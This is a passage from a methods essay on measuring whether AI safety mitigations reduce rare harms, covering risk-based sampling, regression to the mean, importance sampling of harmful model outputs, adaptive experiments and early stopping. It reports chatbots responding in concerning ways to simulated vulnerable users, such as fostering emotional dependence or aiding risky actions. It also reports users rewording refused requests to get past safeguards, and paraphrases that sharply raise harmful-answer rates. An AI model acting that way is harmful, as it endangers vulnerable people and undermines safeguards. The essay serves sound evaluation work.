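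Testing only high-risk conversations also takes a far smaller sample. Distinguishing a harm rate of 5% from one of 3% takes about 1,500 conversations per arm, by the formula in the first section. The tester expects 75 harms with the mitigation off and 45 with it on, and chance would typically shift the difference of 30 by about 11. At five minutes per conversation, a clinician could judge both arms in 250 hours, compared with 17,000 hours under Neyman allocation and 39,000 for a random sample.

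The tester doesn't need a perfect classifier to get most of this saving. The table shows what happens when ordinary conversations dilute the sample.

| Share of sample that is high-risk | Harm rate, off | Harm rate, on | Conversations per arm | Clinician hours, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 3% | 1,500 | 250 |
| 50% | 2.51% | 1.51% | 3,100 | 510 |
| 10% | 0.518% | 0.318% | 16,300 | 2,700 |
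| 1% (random sample) | 0.0698% | 0.0498% | 235,000 | 39,000 |

Halving the share of high-risk conversations in a sample halves the average effect, which alone would quadruple the required sample size. But it also roughly halves the variance, so the required size roughly doubles. Even if only one in ten of the conversations a classifier flags is high-risk, sampling from the flagged conversations would cut the sample to about a fourteenth of the size random sampling would require.

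If the estimate matched the true reduction of 2 points, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6 to 3.4 points. Since high-risk conversations make up 1% of the population, this corresponds to between 60 and 340 fewer harms per million conversations, the same interval that the random test produced with 470,000 conversations. The interval from the 3,000 conversations applies to the whole population only if the mitigation has no effect on the other 99%, and the test provides no evidence about that.

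### Harm outside the sample

The ceiling applies only to benefits. A mitigation cannot lower a harm rate of 0.02% by more than 0.02 points, but could raise it by almost 100 points. As the first section showed, if the harm rate in ordinary conversations rose from 0.02% to about 0.04%, the increase would cancel nearly all the benefit in high-risk conversations. The test on high-risk conversations would still show a reduction of about 2 points, so the developer would release a mitigation with almost no net benefit.

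Adding 1,500 ordinary conversations to each arm of the test would not help much, because the tester would expect less than one harm among them in total. Detecting the rise from 0.02% to 0.04% takes about 118,000 ordinary conversations per arm, or nearly 20,000 hours of a clinician's time.

Supporters of risk-based sampling have two good replies. If the mitigation is an output filter, judges can check ordinary traffic by reading only the few responses the filter blocks. For other mitigations, the tester can look for side effects that are much more common than harm. For example, if a new system prompt raised the refusal rate in ordinary conversations from 1% to 2%, the tester could detect the increase with about 2,300 conversations per arm, and a program could count most of the refusals. This works only for side effects the tester has thought of, a weakness that random sampling avoids.

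### Deciding which cases are risky

A tester who samples by risk needs to know where the risk is, and the text of a conversation may not show this. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance that contained no personal details. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once for a person described in one.

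For highly vulnerable people, the ratings fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile. For people with low vulnerability, they stayed at 5 or 6. The answers were the same in both cases, so a classifier that read only the conversation could not have told the dangerous ones from the safe. Many conversations that a tester labels ordinary may therefore be risky for the person having them.

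People often mention some of their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues also tested questions that included as many as five facts from each profile. The ratings for highly vulnerable people rose to almost 4 but stayed about a point below the ratings from the judge without the profile. The researchers recommend reporting results separately by level of vulnerability. They describe the study as exploratory. They did not check the judge against experts, and they used only three profiles for each level and theme. They also did not test a mitigation, so the study is evidence about where harm is likely but not about where a mitigation would reduce it.

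Risk can also depend on combinations of features. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users. Each simulated user had one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

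Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But obsessive-compulsive disorder was still dangerous in combination with certain aims, such as seeking emotional dependence on the chatbot or help with risky actions. A tester who selected users by diagnosis alone would have missed these combinations. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims drew significantly less of the concerning behaviour.

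The risky combinations also varied from one chatbot to another. When the mitigation is a retrained model, the conversations that were most dangerous with the old model may therefore not be the most dangerous with the new one. A tester who selects cases using only the old model's risks will tend to include the harms that retraining removed and miss those it introduced. Selecting some cases by each model's predicted risk would reduce this problem.

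### Why the worst cases improve anyway

The most obvious way to find risky cases is to collect those that have already led to harm. Suppose a tester takes the 698 conversations in the invented population that were harmful with the mitigation off and reruns them with it on. About 15 would be harmful, an apparent reduction of 98%.

Most of that improvement would have appeared without the mitigation. If the tester reran the same conversations with the mitigation still off, only about 25 would be harmful. High-risk conversations turn harmful one time in twenty, so most of the 500 harmful ones would be harmless on the second run, as would almost all of the 198 ordinary ones. This is regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme outcome tend to have a less extreme one next time, because chance contributed to the first outcome and is unlikely to do so again.

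The fair comparison is between the two fresh runs, where harms fall from 25 to 15. This 40% reduction is the true figure for high-risk conversations. It is still higher than the 29% reduction in the whole population, because almost no harms in ordinary conversations remain in the second run. With so few harms, the tester would also have to run each conversation about three times in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

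How far cases regress depends on how much chance contributed to their original scores. A prompt that draws a harmful response every time would do so again without the mitigation, so the tester can attribute its improvement to the mitigation. A judge's mistakes add to the regression, because if the judge wrongly scored a response as dangerous, it will probably give a new response to the same prompt a lower score.

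Weilnhammer and colleagues ran two experiments that avoid the problem by comparing two versions of each conversation. They found the first chatbot reply that scored 7 or more and made two copies of the conversation up to that point. They left the dangerous reply in one copy and replaced it in the other with a safer version written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both copies, the simulated user then wrote a new message and the chatbot replied. Any tendency for scores to fall after a bad reply would affect both copies equally, so the difference between them measures the effect of the safer reply.

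The chatbot's next reply was significantly less concerning in the copies with the safer version. Over five further replies, the estimated difference was about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, with no significant sign of fading. In the other experiment, the researchers rewrote the user message that came just before the dangerous reply, and again compared a new reply to the rewritten message with a new reply to the original. Rewriting the message also made the chatbot's behaviour less concerning, though a developer cannot rewrite what real users say.

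The effect of 0.4 points applies to conversations that had already escalated. The methods section lists 518 of these, while the results figure gives 482. The first count is 72% of the conversations with the eight chatbots in this part of the study. That share is far higher than a company would see in real traffic, because the researchers had instructed the simulated users to provoke failures. They left out the ninth chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because only two of its 90 conversations qualified. Sampling by risk can therefore yield too few cases when the system is already fairly safe.

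A company would also need to detect the dangerous reply before showing it to the user. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest a classifier that would trigger a safer rewrite. The classifier would sometimes trigger rewrites of harmless replies too, and the experiments did not test the effect of those rewrites.

OpenAI's test on sensitive conversations, described in the first section, also used cases chosen because they were likely to draw bad responses. Regression to the mean would inflate the reported improvement only if the same bad responses were used both to choose the conversations and to score the old model. Anyone building a test set from past failures can avoid this problem by discarding the original responses after selecting the cases and having the old model answer again.

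### When the selected cases are people

Testers cannot test the same person from the same starting point both with and without a mitigation, so they need a control group selected in the same way as the group that receives it. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities. They invited people to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour if moderators had removed one of their comments and Perspective, the tool from the second Nextdoor trial, had also rated it toxic. The chatbots used approaches including telling stories, explaining the community's norms and asking people to reflect on their online behaviour.

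Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the chatbots or to a control group that had no conversation. Everyone in the trial had recently posted a toxic comment, so many would probably have behaved better the following month anyway. The control group shows how much of any improvement would have occurred without the chatbot.

Over the four weeks after the removed comment, the researchers found no significant difference between the treatment and control groups in comment toxicity, further removals or how much people posted. Yet many of the conversations had seemed to go well. In the second of the trial's two waves, 34% of participants showed some self-reflection, and several promised to do better. Without a control group, the friendly conversations and any natural improvement could easily have looked like success.

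The trial may have been too small to find a modest effect. If its seven groups had been equal in size, each would have had about 128 people. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a chatbot's effect on behaviour only if the effect was about 0.35 standard deviations or larger. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and newer models might do better.

The results also suggest a weakness in sampling by risk. People with the highest harm rates have the most room to improve, but they may respond least. Foote and colleagues found that people who had been more toxic before the trial were much more likely to have hostile conversations with the chatbot. They suggest that those who had good conversations may rarely have been toxic to begin with, so they had little behaviour to improve. In that case, sampling the most toxic users would show no benefit because the chatbot can't change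 their behaviour, and sampling everyone else would show none because there was little harm to prevent.

A single bad outcome is also a weak sign of a person's long-term risk. Foote and colleagues cite earlier research finding that over two-thirds of Reddit accounts that post extremely toxic content do so only occasionally. Selecting people by several months of behaviour would identify persistent offenders more reliably and reduce regression to the mean.

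### Sampling a model's rare responses

Some prompts are dangerous even though they seldom draw a harmful response. A prompt that draws one in every 10,000 tries has a 95% chance of drawing none in 500. Importance sampling makes harm more common in the sample by taking responses from a more harm-prone version of the model and reweighting them, on the same principle as the reweighted estimate of the harm rate. For a fixed prompt and k responses, the estimated probability of harm is:

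estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if response xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the tested model gives that response, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the harm-prone version gives it. Suppose the harm-prone version gives harmful responses half the time, and gives each of them 5,000 times as often as the tested model does. A sample of 500 responses from the harm-prone version would contain about 250 harmful ones, each weighted by 1/5,000. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability that the tested model responds harmfully, 1 in 10,000.

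In this ideal case, where every harmful response has the same weight, 500 responses would give an estimate with a typical error of under 5%. Sampling from the real model would take about 5 million responses to reach the same accuracy. In practice, the weights vary, so the reduction in sample size is much smaller.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the method on five open models, using 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They first showed that one response per request is not enough. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also had a rate of 1.6% with one answer per request, but reached only 63.9% with 10,000. A test with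 one answer per request would have missed this difference between the models, and could miss a mitigation's effect in the same way.

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The evidence is weaker for the rarest harms, because they checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per request. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, those responses would contain one harmful answer on average, and often none.

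Small changes in wording made a large difference. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of almost every request without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 2 in 10,000 with the original wording and 45% with the most dangerous paraphrase. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be somewhat too high, for the same reason that the worst conversations improve on a second run. But when the researchers sampled ordinary responses to the most dangerous paraphrases, the results matched the estimates. Testers therefore need to sample different wordings of a request as well as many responses to each.

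The method's main risk is that the harm-prone version may rarely or never produce some kinds of harmful response that the real model gives. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) warns that these kinds get enormous weights on the rare occasions when they appear. Suppose that half of the real model's harmful responses are of a kind that the harm-prone version gives only once in 100,000 tries. If each test samples 500 responses from the harm-prone version, about 99.5% of tests would contain none of that kind and would estimate the risk at around half its true value. The other 0.5% would usually contain one and give an estimate about 100 times too high, which would make the average across all tests correct.

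Long responses make the weights less stable. Each weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word), so small differences compound. If the harm-prone version makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, it makes the whole response about 130 times as likely.

Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of one model at a time, so comparing a model with and without a mitigation requires an estimate for each arm. The difference between two good estimates can be imprecise, as it can with separate active tests. The mitigation may also change which harmful responses are likely, so the harm-prone version may suit one arm better than the other.

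An output filter is easier to test this way, because the tester can use the same responses and sampling weights for both arms and count the harmful responses that the filter blocks. In all cases, the tester must be able to calculate the probability of each response. The method of Angell and colleagues also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial chatbots seldom have.

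### Reaching a rare harm in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the probability that a score s reaches a level τ as a product of conditional probabilities:

Pr(s ≥ τ) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ τ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability that a case which has reached one level also reaches the next. The tester generates a set of cases, scores them and discards those below the first level. The tester then copies the remaining cases to restore the original number, varies the copies at random, and repeats the process at the next level.

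For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be split into four stages, each with a probability of 10%. With 1,000 cases at each stage and no correlation between the copies, the typical error would be about 19% of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 cases for the same accuracy. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because varying the copies takes extra computation and still leaves them somewhat correlated.

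Parulekar and Liu used the method to estimate how often a very small language model would pick a particular next token when given random inputs. These probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They did not apply the method to harmful responses. Their version operates on the model's internal state instead of its text, and its accuracy depends on how well they model the typical states.

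The method also needs a score that shows how close a case is to the event. Yang and colleagues point out that many harms either happen or don't, such as an AI agent deleting important data. The ideal score for an unfinished response would be the probability that it will end in harm, but calculating that probability is as hard as the original problem.

Conversations that deteriorate gradually may be better suited to splitting. In the mental-health audit, concerning behaviour increased on average during conversations, and one of the four common patterns was a steady rise. A tester could continue several copies of every conversation that reached a score of 4, then several copies of those that reached 7, and multiply the shares that went on to each level. Splitting would probably help less with another of the four patterns, where concerning behaviour emerged after the first turn and stayed high,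 because there would be few intermediate stages.

Another approach is to estimate how many responses to a prompt it takes to get a harmful one. Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025) call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. If every response to a prompt has the same risk of being harmful, the average number is one divided by that risk. In the invented population, a high-risk conversation would take an average of 20 responses with the mitigation off and 33 with it on, while an ordinary one would take 5,000.

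The tester will often stop before any harm appears. If 200 responses to a prompt are all harmless, the tester knows only that the first harmful one comes later. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and Davidov and colleagues adapt the survival analysis methods designed for such data. For each prompt, they calculate a lower bound, which is a number of responses that will probably all be harmless. The bound is calibrated to hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%.

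They also vary the number of responses generated for each prompt, using an optimisation procedure to reduce the variance of the estimates behind the bound. This extends sampling by risk from choosing prompts to deciding how long to test each one. But a cautious bound for each arm does not give a cautious estimate of the mitigation's effect. If the bound rises from 2 responses to 3 with the mitigation, the true times could differ by more or less than one response, so the tester would still need to compare the arms directly.

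### From risky traffic to ordinary traffic

A mitigation may not reduce harm by the same proportion across all conversations as it does in high-risk ones. In the invented population, it cuts harm by 40% in high-risk conversations. Applying that figure to all 698 harms would predict that it prevents 279 harms per million, but it actually prevents 200.

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured the same effect in both kinds of traffic, which is rare. He studied whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request. A model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another, partly because it chooses its words at random. Kireyev compared such conversations in public logs to see whether the user sent another message, adjusting for the content of the request and its score from a moderation tool.

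In a sample of GPT-4o's general traffic, a refusal reduced the share of people who continued by 7.6 percentage points. In a sample that deliberately included a higher proportion of risky conversations, the reduction was 2.9 points. A company that used the second estimate to predict the effect in general traffic would expect 1,000 refusals to drive away about 29 people instead of 76.

GPT-4o-mini did not show the same pattern. Its estimated reductions were 1.0 points in general traffic and 4.9 points in the risk-enriched sample, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The outcome was also a downside of refusals rather than a harm they prevent, and the data are observational. Kireyev excluded conversations that showed almost no sign of risk from both samples, so even the "general" sample is not entirely ordinary traffic.

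The results for an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, suggest why people who send risky requests may respond differently to refusals. In the risk-enriched sample, people appeared slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a decrease. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages that followed refusals repeated or escalated the refused request. Many of these people were apparently trying to get around the model's safeguards, so a refusal gave them a reason to try again, whereas someone with an innocent question may leave.

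The same difference could affect a test of a mitigation. A stricter refusal policy might look ineffective in a sample full of users who keep rewording their requests, yet work well for people who ask once in a bad moment. A tester could check for this by recording how often each user retries and estimating the effect separately for users who retry and users who don't. If the risky sample contains enough users from both groups, the tester could then combine the two estimates, weighting each by its group's share of ordinary traffic.

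## Whether an adaptively chosen sample can give a trustworthy estimate

Weighting each group's estimate by the group's share of ordinary traffic works only if the sample contains every group. A tester who samples by risk or by ensemble spread may leave some groups out, and usually changes the sampling as results come in. Omitting groups or changing the sampling can each make an estimate wrong by more than its confidence interval allows for.

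### Units with no chance of selection

The simplest way to use a score is to rank the pool and test the units at the top. In the invented population, a perfect ranking by risk would put all 10,000 high-risk conversations first. A tester who ran 10,000 tests, half of them with the mitigation on, would find a reduction of about 2 percentage points, which is a hundred times the average effect across the whole population.

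Reweighting cannot correct for the missing ordinary conversations. The tester was certain to sample every high-risk conversation, but ordinary ones had no chance of being sampled, so there are no ordinary outcomes to weight. With the mitigation off, the reweighted estimate would include only about 500 of the 698 harms per million. The estimated effect of 200 fewer harms would be right, but only because this mitigation does nothing in ordinary conversations. If it caused 200 new harms there, the estimate would still be 200 fewer harms, although the true net effect would be zero.

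The tester can fix this by drawing units at random, with probabilities that rise with the score but never reach zero. This makes the estimate less precise. If the tester draws units independently, a harmful unit with inclusion probability π adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated number of harms. That is 1 when π is 0.5 and 99 when π is 0.01. A harmful unit with zero probability adds nothing to the estimate or its variance, so excluding it creates a bias that the standard error does not measure.

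In the invented population, the standard error from the 10,000 top-ranked tests is about 39 harms per million. Neyman allocation, the most precise randomised design for the same number of tests, has a standard error of about 319, which is larger than the 200 harms the mitigation prevents. Almost all of that error comes from uncertainty about ordinary conversations. The top-ranked design leaves the tester even less certain about ordinary conversations, but its standard error does not include that uncertainty.

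Leaving units out is safe only when the tester already knows their results, as with recorded responses that an output filter lets through.

### Training a model and reporting an average

An unrepresentative sample can still be good for training a model of the conditional effect, because the model predicts the effect from a unit's features. Its prediction for high-risk conversations doesn't depend on the sample containing the right proportion of ordinary ones.

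The sample needs enough units of each kind that matters. In their ride-hailing study, Gao and colleagues derive an error bound for a linear effect model that depends on how well the tested units cover the relevant features. If the features record only which group a unit belongs to, the bound for a group shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tests in that group.

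The average reduction in harm depends on the reduction in every group. The tester can estimate it by averaging the model's predictions over the whole pool, but some of those predictions will be for groups that the sample barely covered. A model trained only on the 10,000 high-risk conversations might predict the same 2-point reduction everywhere. The tester would then estimate that the mitigation prevents 20,000 harms per million conversations, when only 698 harms occur.

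*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes choosing data to improve a model, which can tolerate biased estimates of the model's error, from choosing data to measure it, which requires unbiased and precise estimates. A tester who wants to do both can train the effect model on every result and report the average from a randomised part of the sample.

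### When the weights explode

Randomised selection can still give an unreliable estimate if some of the probabilities are tiny. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated the error rate of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they sorted similar questions into clusters of about equal size. At each step they picked a cluster at random, then drew a question from it, favouring questions on which the model's answer had high entropy. The probability of drawing a question was the product of the two stages' probabilities. They calculated the error rate from each sample both with LURE's weights and as an unweighted mean.

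The table shows the squared error of the estimates, added up over budgets from 5% to 50% of the questions and averaged over ten runs. The last column is for a different selection rule from the same paper.

| Questions | Random sampling | Two-stage, reweighted | Two-stage, simple mean | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 0.00339 | 0.00531 | 0.00166 | 0.00160 |
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 0.00061 | 0.00117 | 0.00084 | 0.00041 |
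| AI2_ARC (school science) | 0.00058 | 0.00049 | 0.00062 | 0.00039 |

On PubMedQA, the reweighted estimate had about three times the error of the biased simple mean. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to the two stages, whose probabilities are multiplied together. When both are small, dividing by their product gives an enormous weight.

That explanation seems incomplete. If the clusters are the same size and every question within a cluster is equally likely, the product is the same for every question and all the weights equal 1. The extreme weights must come mainly from the entropy scores, which are close to zero when the model is confident. For a true-or-false question, an answer given with 99.9% confidence has about 1/88 of the entropy of one given with 50% confidence. Any question that the model answers confidently but wrongly would therefore get a very large weight if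 drawn. Liu and colleagues blamed this weakness for LURE's poor results.

A tester could accept the bias. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so removing a small bias increases the error if it adds a lot of variance. However, the simple mean of the adaptively chosen sample had a smaller error than random sampling only on PubMedQA. On the other two sets, random sampling had a smaller error and no bias.

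The other response is to change the sampling design, and the same paper provides evidence for it. Its best rule scores a question by averaging −log(p) over the two possible answers, where p is the model's probability for each answer. The score is 0.69 when the model is evenly split and about 3.5 when it is 99.9% confident, so no question scores near zero and the weights stay moderate. The rule's reweighted estimates had lower error than random sampling on all three sets, and slightly lower error than the biased mean on PubMedQA. The paper describes the rule as giving less weight to questions on which the model is deceptively confident, but the published formula gives those questions the highest scores. Some of the rule's advantage is probably luck, since it was the best of nine tried on the same questions.

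Changing the design is also the better choice for rare harms, where a simple mean can be far off. Oversampling hard questions on an exam makes the mean only somewhat wrong, because error rates differ modestly between hard and easy questions. In the invented population, Neyman allocation takes 12% of its sample from high-risk conversations, and a simple mean of that sample would put the average effect at about 0.25 percentage points, 12 times the true value. Comparing the two arms would not cancel this error, because the error is in the estimated difference between them.

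### When later choices depend on earlier results

Estimates can be biased even when every unit has a reasonable chance of selection. Suppose that two kinds of conversation both have a harm rate of 5%. A tester runs 500 of each, then 900 more of the kind that looked more harmful and 100 more of the other. By chance, the higher of the two initial rates will average 5.55% and the lower 4.45%. Adding the new conversations brings the higher rate down to 5.20% on average, but raises the lower one only to 4.54%, because it gets fewer new conversations. Each kind is equally likely to have started with the higher or the lower rate, so its estimate averages 4.87%, slightly below the true 5%.

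*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) gives a similar example with two treatments, in which the treatment that looks better halfway through gets 90% of the remaining trials. More data corrects an early estimate that is too high by chance, but an estimate that is too low may stay that way because the treatment gets fewer trials.

Most research on this problem concerns bandit algorithms, which divide trials among several options while learning which is best. Earlier work showed that these algorithms bias the average result for each option downward. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) derives the approximate size of this bias for widely used algorithms, provided they are stable, and its effect on the standardised statistics used in significance tests. In the example above, the bias of 0.13 points is small compared with the standard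 error of 0.6 to 0.9 points. It would matter more to a tester who pooled results from hundreds of kinds of conversation, because pooling would reduce the random error but not the bias.

Dividing each outcome by its selection probability removes the bias, but the 2019 paper finds that the resulting estimates may not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. The usual 95% interval relies on that distribution, so it may contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

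When sampling is adaptive, an ordinary significance test can be least reliable if the mitigation has no effect, which is the case where the test is meant to limit false positives. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) proves that whether standard estimates become normally distributed in large samples can depend on whether the true difference between two options is zero. If one option is clearly better, the algorithm settles on it and the sample sizes become predictable, but if the two are equal, one of them gets most of the trials at random.

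*Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes practical settings in which the effect of adaptive sampling becomes negligible and ordinary confidence intervals remain valid. A tester who uses a pilot to set the sampling rates for a few large groups, then keeps those rates fixed, is probably close to such a setting if the pilot is a small part of the total sample.

### Valid intervals from adaptive data

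The most dependable remedy is to use separate samples for selection and estimation. The tester uses the pilot to choose the sampling probabilities, fixes them, and calculates the estimate only from new units. In the example with two kinds of conversation, the second-stage results alone would average 5% for both kinds. But the kind that looked safer would have only 100 conversations, so its standard error would be 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.9 for all 600.

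The tester can recover some of that precision by averaging the two stages' estimates with weights fixed in advance. Pooling all the conversations caused the bias because it made the weights depend on the results. The first stage counted for 36% of the final estimate when its result was high and 83% when its result was low.

A second remedy uses all the data and relies on a martingale limit theorem. Errors form a martingale difference sequence if each new one averages zero given everything that happened before it. The tester can ensure this by choosing each unit first and then assigning the mitigation at random. The sum of many such errors is approximately normal under certain conditions, even though earlier results influenced which units the tester chose.

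Gao and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for their adaptive experiment, which allows confidence intervals of the usual form for the effect on a given type of user. The theorem requires the mix of selected units and the variance of their results to stabilize as the experiment grows. Every feature in the effect model must also keep varying among the selected units, so the theorem does not cover a rule that eventually excluded a whole group. The proof assumes that the effect is a linear function of the features, which is a strong assumption for a neural network trained on chatbot conversations. In the conference version, they also claim near-optimality only in the linear setting.

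The first version's claim that the estimates are exactly unbiased given the full list of units the rule selected looks too strong. In the earlier example, that list reveals which kind of conversation had the higher first-stage rate, and the estimate for that kind averages 5.20% instead of 5%. Estimated effects would be biased in the same way. The limit theorem and the error bound do not depend on this claim.

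Limit theorems describe how estimates behave as samples grow, so they give little assurance to a tester with 300 expert judgements. *Active Treatment Effect Estimation via Limited Samples* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops an estimator with error bounds that hold at a given sample size, and calculates how many samples it needs. The paper also extends the estimator to social networks, where treating one person can affect another. In simulations and experiments on real data, the estimator was more accurate with fewer samples than both traditional estimators that rely on large-sample normality and others with finite-sample guarantees. Bounds of this kind are generally wider than necessary, so a tester should check whether they are narrow enough to be useful.

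Related work adapts the share of units assigned to each arm. Neopane, Ramdas and Singh (2025), in *Optimistic Algorithms for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect*, argue that large-sample analyses do not account for the loss from having to learn the best allocation during the experiment. *Logarithmic Neyman Regret for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect* reports that earlier methods with finite-sample guarantees performed poorly in practice, and proposes one that clips the assignment probabilities to keep them away from zero and one.

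Adapting the assignment probabilities adds little precision to a mitigation test. Among high-risk conversations, the best allocation would put 56% in the arm with the mitigation off, where outcomes vary slightly more. That would reduce the variance of the estimated effect by only about 1.5% compared with an even split. The tester can keep the assignment probabilities at 50% and adapt only the choice of units, which avoids the complications of changing them.

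### Looking at the results early

Testers also adapt when they check the results during a test and stop once the difference is significant. Suppose a mitigation does nothing and the tester checks halfway through and again at the end, using the 5% threshold each time. Each check has a 5% chance of a false positive, and both give one about 1.7% of the time because the second includes the data from the first. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 5 + 5 − 1.7, or 8.3%.

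More checks make it worse. For a normally distributed estimate checked at equal intervals, the standard calculation gives:

| Number of checks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

In a test of 235,000 conversations per arm, a tester who checked the results after every 23,500 would have about a one in five chance of approving a useless mitigation or rejecting a harmless one. If the tester kept collecting data and checking forever, a false positive would be certain eventually.

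The traditional solution is to plan the checks and require stronger evidence at each. The O'Brien-Fleming method, common in clinical trials, requires very strong evidence at early checks and less at later ones. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with one check halfway through, the difference at that check has to exceed 2.37 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a test with no early check.

Other methods let the tester check the results at any time, and some of them work like a bet. Suppose the output filter replayed on recorded responses has no effect on balance. A gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets at even odds that each new differing pair will favour the filter will not make money on average, and the chance that their money ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare that the filter works as soon as the gambler's money reaches 20, with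 a false positive rate of at most 5% however often they check.

A gambler who bets half of the money each time would reach 20 after eight pairs in a row that favour the filter, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. A one-sided test with a fixed sample needs only five out of five. The betting method needs three more pairs because it lets the tester check the result after every pair and continue after one that goes against the filter. In the invented population, eight pairs would take an average of 40,000 replayed conversations.

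The same idea gives confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops and for whatever reason, including a lack of money. The tester places a separate bet against every possible effect size, and the interval consists of the sizes whose bets have not yet reached 20. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

### Stopping when a minority is harmed

Early checks also protect people in the test if the mitigation is harming them. But a check on the average effect can miss harm to a small group. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a trial of 2,000 people in which the treatment harmed 10% of them and had no effect on the rest. An O'Brien-Fleming test at the halfway point stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, even when the harm to that group was one standard deviation.

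Averaging over all participants can hide harm to a small group. If a tenth of the participants suffer a harm of one standard deviation, the overall average rises by only 0.1 standard deviations. Halfway through the trial, that is about 1.6 standard errors, well short of the required 2.37. In the harmed group alone, the same effect would be about 5 standard errors.

Adam and colleagues developed a method called CLASH to find this group during the trial. At each check, it estimates how much the treatment increases harm for each participant, using a model trained on other participants. It then converts the estimate into a weight, which is roughly the probability that the treatment is harming that person:

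weight = 1 − Φ((δ − estimated increase in harm) / standard error)

Here δ is the smallest increase worth detecting. If δ is 0.1, a participant with an estimated increase of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.98. A participant with an estimated increase of zero and a standard error of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.16. CLASH then runs an ordinary stopping test using these weights.

Leaving each participant's data out of the model that sets their weight is a form of sample splitting. Without it, people who had bad outcomes by chance could get high weights, and the test would show harm where there was none.

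In simulations with 4,000 participants and a harmed group of 12.5%, CLASH stopped trials significantly more often than a test of the average effect. When the harm was large, it did as well as a test given the harmed group in advance. When the treatment was harmless, it did not stop trials more often than the alternatives.

Adam and colleagues also applied CLASH to data from a technology company's experiment, which tested a software update on 500,000 users. The update made the experience much worse in one of eight regions and better in two others. With a check after every 20,000 users, CLASH would have stopped the experiment after 40,000 users, as would a test that looked only at the worst region. A test on the average across all users would have stopped it after 60,000. When the researchers shuffled the order of the users 1,000 times, CLASH stopped at the same check as the worst-region test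 in 63% of cases.

A developer may prefer to stop the test only for the harmed group and continue it for everyone else. That group will then be under-represented in the final data, so the developer has to give more weight to the group's early results when estimating the average effect. This works only if the effect in that group would have stayed the same, which the developer can't check without later results from the group.

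CLASH needs a lot of data, and Adam and colleagues report that it performs poorly with samples as small as 200 or with hundreds of features. Rare harms require even more data. Suppose a mitigation raised the harm rate in high-risk conversations from 3% to 5%. Even a tester who could recognise every high-risk conversation would need about 3,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A trial on random traffic would have to include 300,000 conversations to collect that many, and CLASH would need more because it has to identify the high-risk group first.

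### Stopping once an estimate is precise

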